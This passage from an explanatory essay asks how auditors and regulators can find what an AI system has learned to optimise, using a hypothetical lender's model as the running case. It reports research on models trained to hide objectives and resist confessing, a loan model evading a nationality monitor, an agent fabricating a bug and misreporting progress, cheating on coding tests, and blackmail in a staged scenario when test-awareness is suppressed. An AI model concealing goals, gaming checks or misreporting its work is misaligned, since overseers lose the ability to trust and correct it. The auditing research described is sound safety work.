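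Prediction is still a demanding standard for language models. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two lets an observer infer the third. Observers can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety, then infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, they are unsure of both the desires and the beliefs. Saying that the model wants to reduce its training loss helps about as little as saying that a dog wants to maximise its genetic fitness.

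Smith and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a loan model from an earlier study by Farquhar and colleagues. The model was rewarded in training for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries of applications. It learned to summarise disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't detect. This could be a plan to deceive the monitor, or a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities, without any representation of the monitor. Smith and colleagues expect the reflex, because the training was so narrow, but say that it would take further investigation to tell. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI scheming for often skipping such investigation and describing models as having intentions that the findings don't support.

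### Cases on which the candidates disagree

To tell objectives apart, an auditor needs many decisions, and she should choose the applications so that the candidates predict different answers. For the lenders above, these five applicants would do:

| Chance of default, value if repaid | Limit of 10% | Limit of 14.3% | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, £1,000 (Ana) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
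| 5%, £1,000 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 12%, £1,000 | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| 5%, £200 (Ben) | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| 20%, £2,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |

The first two applicants don't help tell the lenders apart, however often they apply. The third distinguishes the cautious lender from the others, and either of the last two distinguishes a lender using a fixed limit from one seeking profit.

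Probability theory makes the same point. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are two candidate objectives and $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are the decisions, and the model's lapses are independent, then

$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid d_1,\dots,d_n)}{P(R_2 \mid d_1,\dots,d_n)} = \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(d_i \mid R_1)}{P(d_i \mid R_2)}.$$

Suppose a model acts on its objective 90% of the time. A decision on which the candidate objectives favour different choices then changes the odds between them by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and three such decisions that all support the same objective change the odds by a factor of 729. Decisions on which the candidates favour the same choice leave the odds unchanged, even if there are ten thousand of them.

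The auditor could test whether the roofer's lender's model uses fluency only as a sign of who will repay. She could write pairs of applications that differ only in their prose and add ten years of perfectly repaid loans to both. If the gap in approvals stays the same, the model probably selects fluent writers regardless of whether they are likely to repay. She would first have to check that the repayment record raises approvals at all, because a model that couldn't process the record would also leave the gap unchanged. Arghal and colleagues warn against confusing an agent's goals with its capabilities in this way.

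The method only compares objectives that someone has thought of. Langosco and colleagues could test "go to the wall" because it had occurred to them, and they acknowledge that other objectives might also explain what their agents did. Some newer methods search more widely. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) describes one that infers a range of rewards from a language model's outputs and uses the width of that range to measure how much remains ambiguous. But a wide search still depends on the outputs it starts from. Arghal and colleagues list what behavioural experiments would need to identify a goal for certain, including an agent that pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for language models.

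The auditor may not need to identify the objective with certainty. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that finding a unique reward is often unnecessary, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same result in a given use. If two remaining candidates would approve the same people among everyone likely to apply, it hardly matters to applicants which is correct. It can start to matter if the applicants change. Before applicants used chatbots, an auditor of the roofer's lender would have had little reason to distinguish selecting fluent writers from selecting good payers.

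## Can examining a model's internals and training find its objective?

Auditors can only test objectives they have thought of, and an auditor reviewing loan refusals is unlikely to think of prose style first. A model's training data and activations might suggest objectives that its decisions don't. To test this, researchers need a model whose objective they know and auditors who don't know it.

### A model trained to please its graders

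Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built such a model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). This is the model that did not reveal its motives when Lindsey and colleagues examined it. Its objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. A reward model can have quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents that described dozens of these quirks as established facts. They then trained it to act on many of them and to conceal why.

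The finished model put chocolate in recipes, recommended bottled water, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. It also acted on quirks it had read about but never been rewarded for in training. This is the best evidence that the model had a single objective, to do whatever reward models score highly, rather than just a list of separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do. The three that could examine its weights and search its training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

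The successful teams combined evidence from the model's odd behaviour, internals and training documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the interpretability tools used to win this game helped auditors trace the strange behaviour to the training data responsible. Marks and colleagues also introduced a conversational technique, in which the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

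The experiment can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the fourth team had neither. That team's failure could also have been bad luck, since it was the only one in that position.

### Sparse autoencoders

One of the main internal tools was the sparse autoencoder. A model's activation at one point in a text is a list of thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything to a person by themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

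$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a dictionary entry (called a feature), and $f_i(x)$ measures how active that feature is. Training rewards the network for reproducing $x$ accurately while keeping nearly all the $f_i(x)$ at zero. Many of the features respond to something recognisable, such as numerical limits.

Someone still has to work out what each feature means, usually by reading the passages that activate it most. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) gives an example of how this can mislead. One feature responded to passages about neutron capture and a conference on graph algorithms, so a reader might have labelled it "technical writing". A different tool linked it to "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", which suggests that it responds to text the model treats as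 made up. When the researchers suppressed the feature in a staged scenario, the number of attempts in which the model's output mentioned being tested fell from 28 to 10 out of 50.

In the roofer's case, an auditor might find that a feature for non-native phrasing activates when the model processes his statement. This would show that the model had detected his style, but not that the style led to the refusal. To test that, she would have to suppress the feature and see whether the decision changed.

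### Automated auditors

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that could investigate the same model many times, starting fresh each time. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents often settled on an early hypothesis and neglected others. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

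Interpretability and searching the training data were both key to winning. But Anthropic had also used this model while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers trained half the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and half on documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

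An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
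| A helper model supplies the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not read the model's activations, but they require more control over the text than an ordinary chat window offers. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training. With the stronger secrecy training, they made the agent slightly worse. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points.

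The results behind these averages varied widely between behaviours. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. For one of these models, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 investigations using conversation alone, compared with 8 when it also had a sparse autoencoder. Other models gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this favouritism. But when the agent had these models write users' messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

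Agents also missed evidence that their tools gave them. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A human expert might have used this clue better, so the low scores for internal tools partly reflect the agent's limitations.

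None of the tools in *AuditBench* searched the training data, which may be why its results for internal tools look so much worse than those of the original experiment. The training data in that experiment included invented documents that described the quirks outright. The lender's training data contain no document about favouring fluent writers, but an auditor could calculate from the old applications and their outcomes that fluent writers repaid more often, which would give her a candidate objective to test.

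### Putting activations into words

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language, so an auditor doesn't have to interpret thousands of features. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. They used about a million training examples with known answers, such as which words came just before the activation.

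One test used models that hint at a secret word, such as "gold", without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, the oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after further training. It could identify from an innocuous prompt that one model had been trained on risky financial advice. An auditor could compare the lender's model in the same way if she had a copy from before the lender trained it.

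The oracle often answers even when its confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of an oracle's free-text answers were too generic to check. It also describes a partial remedy of asking the same question several times and keeping only the answers that mostly agree.

An activation oracle can learn only from examples whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this restriction by using two copies of the model. One copy writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average error

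$$\lVert h-\hat{h}(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{h}(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

A low error doesn't guarantee that the description is true. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text to keep the descriptions readable, but the descriptions still contained made-up details. For example, if a text mentioned a dynasty, the description might name a king the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and try to confirm them by other means.

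They tested these descriptions on the model that Marks and colleagues had built, without giving the auditing agent any training data. Anthropic reports that the agent found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the descriptions, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. This is good evidence that activations alone can reveal an objective, although the agent still failed in most attempts.

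Gurnee and colleagues use a cheaper method, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate how a small change in the activation there changes the activation in the final layer, and average this over many positions in 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

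Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying a new activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its effect on the final layer. The model's ordinary output step then converts this estimate into a ranked list of words.

When Gurnee and colleagues applied this to the model from the auditing game, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words as it began its answers, even to questions like "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word ever appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. But the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who did not would have seen them among more ordinary words, such as "chat" and "assistant", and might have overlooked them.

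### Training models to report on themselves

Having the model describe its own workings would be simpler. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests whether models can be trained to do this, using the results of interpretability methods as the correct answers. The trained models could answer some new questions about their internals, and usually described themselves better than a different model could. However, a model trained this way could learn to repeat the interpretability methods' mistakes.

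Getting a model to admit misbehaviour is a different problem. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in models, which at first often confessed to them readily. The researchers had to train the models not to confess, and the confession rate fell furthest when the training explicitly penalised confessions. Altering the models' activations to make them more honest was an unreliable way to reverse this, because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

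Gurnee and colleagues had more success with counterfactual reflection training. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect on what it was doing, and trained it to answer with honest, principled reflections. They then tested it without interruptions. In one set of tests, an agent that had failed to find a software bug and created one itself had to report its progress. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 (openly admitting the bug was fake) to 1 (presenting it as real). When the researchers removed the activations associated with 176 words about ethics and reflection, the score rose back to 0.22. The training had therefore changed what the model represented internally while it wrote its report.

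The agent in that test had a record of its misconduct in its context. The lender's model has no such record of why it refused the roofer, and may not represent the influence of his prose in any form it can report. Training the model to be honest would remove a reason to conceal that influence, but would not necessarily make the model aware of it.

### Are planted objectives a fair test?

The main objection to these experiments is that an objective planted by researchers may be much easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this, citing research by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. An objective that formed gradually, over many kinds of training, might leave more diffuse traces.

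Results from Gurnee and colleagues give some support to this worry. They examined a model that was first trained on invented documents about cheating on programming tasks and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were already prominent in its activations after the training on documents, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthened the signal, but a method that detects it may partly be detecting the effects of the documents. The same could be true of "reward" and "bias" in the model from the auditing game.

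One reply is that only a planted objective gives researchers a known answer to score auditors against. Researchers can also make the plants less artificial. Karvonen and colleagues used some models trained mostly on ordinary conversations, with only a tenth of the data containing the secret, and *AuditBench* varied how the behaviours were planted. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and the low success rates on the hardest models suggest that results on the easier ones overstate how well auditing works. In January 2026, Anthropic tested whether its pre-release audits could catch models trained to sabotage it openly, which should be easier than finding a concealed objective.

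A better reply comes from faults that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian to a user who had written in English, late at night, about drinking vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of the model's activations, which suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker even before the word "vodka" appeared. When they changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

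This led them to look for a fault in the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated replies. Training had therefore treated foreign-language replies to English prompts as correct, and the model had apparently learned to infer which language the user "really" spoke. The lender's model may be making a similar inference about the roofer.

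The case shows that internal tools can help find the cause of a real fault, but it was easy in some respects. A reply in Russian is obvious, so the investigators knew where to start, and they worked for the company that held the training data. A lender's preference for fluent writers would be harder to notice because it produces only refusals that look normal.

### What a clean audit is worth

If an audit finds nothing, the model may still have a hidden objective. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that it has one, and her method finds such objectives 42% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the probability is still

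$$\frac{0.10\times 0.58}{0.10\times 0.58+0.90}\approx 6\%.$$

With a method that works 13% of the time, it would be about 9%, so the audit would hardly have changed her mind.

Some interpretability researchers doubt that internal tools can rule out a hidden objective. Gurnee and colleagues say they are not comfortable claiming that their method is sufficient for monitoring. Their experiments suggest that models can carry out well-practised tasks without using the representations the method reads, so it might miss a bad habit that training had reinforced often enough. The method also identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token. Lindsey and colleagues have a similar worry about their graphs.

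The lender's preference for fluent writers could easily be a habit of this kind. After thousands of similar decisions in training, the model may respond to fluent prose as automatically as it does to grammar. A tool that detects deliberate scheming would then miss the preference, because it involves no scheming.

Internal evidence can still correct a misleading behavioural test. Anthropic found signs that Claude suspected it was being evaluated on 26% of the problems in one popular programming benchmark, but in less than 1% of the real conversations examined. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive and did so in none of 180 attempts. It did so in 13 when Gurnee and colleagues suppressed activations associated with words like "fictional" and "simulation". A regulator who sends test applications to the lender therefore has to consider whether the model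 identifies them as tests. She could make them more realistic or check the activations for signs of suspicion.

### Who could do the work

Computing cost is no longer the main obstacle for models of moderate size. Training an activation oracle for Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, took 90 chip-hours on H200s, or $360 if a chip rents for $4 an hour. The word lists that Gurnee and colleagues use cost even less because an auditor calculates one matrix per layer and can reuse it for every text.

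The longer descriptions take much more compute to produce, because they require reinforcement learning on two copies of the model and then hundreds of tokens for every activation. If each description is 300 tokens long, describing every activation in one layer for a 500-token application would take 150,000 tokens. An auditor could do this for a few suspicious refusals, but not for the lender's whole archive.

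Skilled staff are harder to find than chips, although automated agents may reduce the need for them. Anthropic already uses agents to help audit its own models, but its broadest automated search, which found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, relied on a person to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. University groups and specialist firms could do similar work on open models, since several of these research teams have released their code and trained models.

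Access is the bigger problem. If the lender rents its model through an online service, it probably has no copy of the weights, so it couldn't let an auditor read the activations even if it wanted to. The developer has the weights and the original training data, while the lender has the loan records and the reward it used. The auditor might need cooperation from both, and whether she can compel it depends on the law.

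To investigate a suspected preference like the one that harmed the roofer, she should probably start with the old loan records and matched applications, which take few resources to use and don't require the weights. If the results suggested a preference she couldn't explain, she would have a specific reason to ask the developer for access to the activations.

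## What do duties to document and publish a system's design reveal?

An auditor who suspects that the lender's model favours fluent writers needs records that the roofer will never receive, such as the reward, the old loans and the test results. Several laws require companies to write such records, and a few require them to publish some of them. The EU's AI Act is the most direct, because it will require providers of high-risk systems to record "what the system is designed to optimise for".

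### The technical file

The phrase comes from point 2(b) of Annex IV, the act's list of what a high-risk system's technical documentation must contain. The European Commission's official text, *Annex IV*, lists it alongside the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the relevance of the different parameters.

No provider has to write this file yet. The European Union's Omnibus law of 2026 kept the wording of the duty but postponed it from August 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed areas such as credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the lender starts using its model in November 2027 and does not change the design, it may never have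 to write the file. It is debatable whether retraining on newer loans counts as a significant change.

If the lender does have to write the documentation, its entry under point 2(b) could be "to predict whether a borrower will keep up repayments for twelve months". That would be accurate and more useful than anything in the roofer's letter, since a regulator would notice the twelve-month cut-off. But the model also favours fluent writers, and because nobody designed it to, the lender could leave that preference out of this entry and still comply.

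The act recognises that a system can have objectives nobody wrote down. Its definition of an AI system, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IV* reproduces, covers systems with "explicit or implicit objectives". In its 2025 guidelines on the definition, the Commission explained that people may deduce implicit objectives from a system's behaviour, and that such objectives may come from the training data. An implicit objective in this sense is very close to a learned objective. But legislators used the idea only to decide which systems count as AI, and Annex IV has no entry for implicit objectives.

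Other entries in the file might help an auditor more than point 2(b). The provider must describe its training data and how it labelled the data, which would show that the lender has no outcomes for people it turned away. It must explain why its performance measures are appropriate, so the lender would have to defend counting a default in month thirty as a success. It must also list foreseeable unintended outcomes and include signed test reports. If the lender had ever compared applications that differed only in how polished the writing was, the file should include the results.

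The annex does not specifically require the lender to run that comparison. The provider must report the measures it used to test for potentially discriminatory impacts. A careful provider might consider applicants who learned the language as adults, but one that tested only for sex and age would learn nothing about the effect of prose. Small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger ones, may also use a simplified form, which the Commission has not yet produced.

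### Who may read it

Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, read the draft act as requiring two kinds of explainability. One helps the people who operate a system use it properly. The other, which includes Annex IV, helps verify that the system complies with the act. The provider is the first to verify this. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, worried that the draft gave little guidance on certifying transparency and might let providers regulate themselves.

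That worry was justified for credit. Among the listed areas, only biometric systems may currently need an outside body to assess them before they go on the market, so the lender will check its own file. National authorities can read the file afterwards, but they would need a reason to pick this lender from all the companies they supervise.

A complaint could prompt a request for a system's documentation. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the AI Act, if they need it for their work. If the regulator doesn't already have the file, it must request it from the company. The ombudsman who spent more than a year on the Finnish loan case could use this route in a future case and would receive the lender's stated objective and test results.

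The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the act, has stronger powers over the systems it supervises. It can inspect premises, copy records, order a company to explain its system and give access to it, and appoint outside experts. An investigator with those powers could test what the model had learned instead of relying on the file alone.

The roofer has no right to read the file. An entry in the public EU database of high-risk systems needs only a basic description of the information a system uses and its operating logic. For the lender, that could be a sentence about income, debts and a statement of purpose.

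The lender may not know enough to write a full file. If it turns a general-purpose model into a credit system, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though another company did most of the training. That company must normally supply documentation and technical access, but the amended act exempts it if it clearly specified that its system was not to become a high-risk one, which it could do in its standard terms. The act separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and access the provider will get, but a small lender has little bargaining power with a large AI company.

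### A feed with a published formula

Publishing the design reveals much more when part of the objective is a list of numbers that somebody chose, as it is for many social media feeds. In 2023 Twitter published code for its recommender system, which chooses the posts each user sees, and soon afterwards published the weights it used to rank those posts.

For every candidate post, a neural network predicted the probability that this user would react in each of ten ways. The software multiplied each probability $p_k$ by a weight $w_k$ and added up the results:

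$$\text{score}=\sum_k w_k\,p_k.$$

The table applies six of the published weights to two invented posts, a roofer's photo of a finished roof and an insult aimed at a political party. Each cell gives an invented probability and what it adds to the score.

| Reaction | Weight | Photo of a roof | Political insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20%, adds 0.100 | 5%, adds 0.025 |
| Repost | 1 | 2%, adds 0.020 | 2%, adds 0.020 |
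| Reply | 13.5 | 1%, adds 0.135 | 5%, adds 0.675 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | 0.1%, adds 0.075 | 0.5%, adds 0.375 |
| Negative feedback, such as asking to see less | −74 | 0.05%, subtracts 0.037 | 0.4%, subtracts 0.296 |
| Report | −369 | 0%, no effect | 0.02%, subtracts 0.074 |
| Score | | 0.293 | 0.725 |

The insult scores much higher than the photo, even though users are four times as likely to like the photo and eight times as likely to give negative feedback on the insult. The negative weights do limit the insult's score, which would fall just below the photo's if the chance of negative feedback rose from 0.4% to 1%.

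The published weights tell a reader more than any explanation of a single recommendation would. "You are seeing this because you often reply to political posts" would be a true account of why a user saw the insult, but it would not show how the system weighs replies against likes. With the weights, anyone can calculate that trade-off, even for future posts.

The weights do not directly measure how much Twitter valued each kind of reaction. According to its documentation, engineers originally set them so that each kind contributed about equally on average. Replies are rarer than likes, and a reply counts for 27 times as much. The engineers later adjusted the weights to improve "platform metrics", which Twitter did not name in the documentation. If the metric was time spent on the site or advertising revenue, the published formula was only a means to it, and Twitter had not published its purpose.

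The learned part of the system was also missing from the formula. The network that predicted the reactions had about 48 million parameters, and Twitter withheld its training data for privacy reasons. If the network had learned to expect few replies to posts in awkward English, those posts would rank lower, much as the roofer's application did, and the list of weights would not show it. Other software chose the candidate posts before the ranking and filtered them afterwards. Engineers could change the weights at any time, so an outsider could not assume that the published ones were still in use a month later.

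In January 2026, X (formerly Twitter) published code for a newer system built on the same kind of network as its chatbot, Grok. The network predicts reactions such as likes, replies, shares, time spent on a post, blocks and reports. The software again adds up these predictions using weights, positive for welcome reactions and negative for unwelcome ones, but the release did not include the values of the weights.

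The signs of the weights alone don't determine the ranking, even in the small example. If the weight on replies were 1 instead of 13.5 and the other weights stayed the same, the photo would score 0.168 and the insult 0.100, so the order would reverse. The 2026 release therefore describes a newer system but reveals less about its objective than the 2023 release did.

### What the ranking does to readers

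Even a complete formula would not show what people read or whether they are glad they read it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, without relying on anything Twitter had published. In February 2023 they collected about ten posts from the top of each participant's ranked Twitter feed and about ten of the latest posts from accounts the participant followed, then asked the 806 participants about both sets.

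Of the political posts the ranking selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% showed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological set. Participants slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but they did not prefer the ranked political posts, which made them feel worse about their political opponents.

The researchers also simulated a feed that ranked posts by what participants said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility but may have contained more posts from the reader's own side, so this objective may have had a drawback too.

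The experiment took place weeks before Twitter published its weights. It measured the whole system at one moment, so it can't show which part, such as the weight on replies, caused the extra anger. But it showed that the ranking favoured anger, which a regulator could not have learned from the code. Anger has no weight in the formula, so Twitter could have documented its design perfectly without revealing this.

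### What large platforms must disclose

Twitter published its weights voluntarily. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The article does not expressly require numbers, so a platform could probably comply by writing that it ranks posts mainly by how likely the user is to interact with them. That description would be true whether the insult or the photo ranks higher in the example.

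Article 40 goes further for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators can require them to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their recommender systems. Researchers vetted by a regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections or mental health, under a detailed procedure in effect since October 2025. A vetted team could in principle repeat the experiment by Milli and colleagues using the platform's own records, which would help separate the effect of the weights from that of the rest of the system.

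The Commission has begun to use these powers. In January 2025 it requested internal documents from X about its recommender system and recent changes to it. In October 2025 it reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over researchers' access to public data, its verification badges and its advertising archive, but not over how it ranks posts. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X to the risks of the recommender system, including the switch to Grok.

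The two European laws also restrict how regulators can combine what they learn. For AI built into the largest platforms, the Omnibus makes the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits the starting point. But its preamble allows authorities to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If an official learned from an Annex IV file what a platform's system was designed to optimise for, they might need the platform's permission to use that information in a Digital Services Act case about its feed.

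### Developers of general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Google, have a similar duty in the EU. Annex XI of the AI Act uses nearly the same words as Annex IV to require them to record what a model is designed to optimise for. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation must include details of the development process, and developers must give it to the AI Office on request.

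Many developers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) turns the annex into a commitment to keep model documentation up to date. Developers describe the training in general terms on the accompanying form, where the sample answer names next-word prediction followed by training on human preferences.

An answer at that level of detail would be true of many models. It would not show which answers the raters preferred, what an automatic checker rewarded, or how the developer weighted the different rewards. It also would not show that a developer had accidentally graded its models' chains of thought, as OpenAI did. The AI Office can ask for more, but a company that followed the sample's style would have done roughly what the form suggests.

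The code's chapter on safety, which covers only the most capable models, comes closer to revealing the learned objective. Developers must tell the AI Office how they intend a model to behave. When they assess severe risks, they must also consider the model's tendencies, including whether it pursues goals of its own or resists changes to them, and they must normally let qualified outsiders evaluate it. These duties would let the office compare a model's intended behaviour with some evidence of its actual behaviour. The comparison is meant to catch dangers such as a loss of human control, so it would be unlikely to cover a slight preference for good prose.

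California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no equivalent of the annex's phrase. It applies to developers of the largest models, with extra duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Before releasing a model, a developer must publish its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers above that threshold must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and state how far outside evaluators took part, though they don't have to hire any.

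The act's duty to report critical safety incidents to the state does bear on what a model has learned. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Such a report would be strong evidence that the model was pursuing something its developer had not intended, but the duty begins only once somebody has noticed the deception. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

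Colorado's SB 26-189 concerns systems that make decisions about people, so it is closer to the roofer's case. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that from January 2027 developers must provide the companies that use their systems with documentation on intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations and appropriate human review. The list does not include the reward, though a developer would presumably have to disclose that its model favoured fluent writers as a limitation if it had discovered this. For now, a court order in a case about the state's earlier act bars Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the new one.

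### Hidden objectives as deception

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, proposed a different approach. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* would apply the existing ban on deceptive practices, in Section 5 of the FTC Act, to companies that market AI systems. A company could then break the law by not disclosing an objective.

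The FTC's central claim, quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), is that companies are likely to deceive consumers if they steer their systems "toward unexpected objectives" and away from those that users set or would reasonably expect. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that the expected objective is generally accuracy. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describes the FTC's example of a company that, without telling anyone, trains its model to override correct facts in order to redress what its developers regard as historical injustices.

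The FTC (2026) emphasised ideological objectives when it announced the proposal, but Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the theory as covering "ideological or other objectives". A shopping assistant that secretly favoured products with a high commission would seem to be covered, and a customer would probably care more about that than about most of what Annex IV requires.

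A company could still pursue such an objective if it told people. The FTC paragraph reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) suggests that a company make truthful statements about "the aims of its model". According to National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026), the disclosure must "dispel the notion that the system is designed to give the best answer possible", so a line in the terms of service would not be enough. It must also be more prominent the further the system departs from what people expect.

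This would make ordinary users aware of an objective, whereas the European files go to regulators. But the proposal is about deliberate steering, and Inside Privacy notes that the FTC generally sets aside inaccuracies that result from technical limitations, such as hallucinations. Nobody steered the lender's model towards fluent writers, so that preference would probably fall outside the proposal. A company might even have a reason not to look for such preferences, because if an audit found one and the company left it in place, it would be harder to call the preference an accident.

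The FTC's main target is state law. It argues that Colorado's act could push developers to distort accurate outputs by making companies liable for discriminatory outcomes, and that federal law overrides the act where the two conflict. Suppose the developer of the lender's model trained it to give less weight to fluent prose, to avoid disadvantaging people who learned the language as adults. Under the FTC's theory, the developer might have to tell the lender about this change. Yet giving fluency less weight could make the model more accurate once applicants use chatbots to write their statements. Whether the change counts as suppressing accuracy therefore depends on which applicants the FTC uses to measure accuracy.

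PPC Land points out that the proposal doesn't define where routine safety training ends and prohibited steering begins. This gap is serious because developers train nearly every chatbot to decline some requests and to be polite, and neither aim is accuracy. The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the agency judge which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that its vagueness would invite improper pressure on developers. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, considers the theory of deception fairly aggressive and finds no meaningful argument that federal law displaces state AI laws.

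Comments closed on 31 July 2026, and Legal 500 reports that the FTC still listed the statement as proposed in mid-October. Adopting the statement would not by itself create a new legal duty. The FTC would have to bring a case against a particular company and show that the company had steered its system towards an undisclosed objective. To show this, the agency would need much the same evidence about training and behaviour as the lender's auditor.

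## How should explanation duties be written in light of this evidence?

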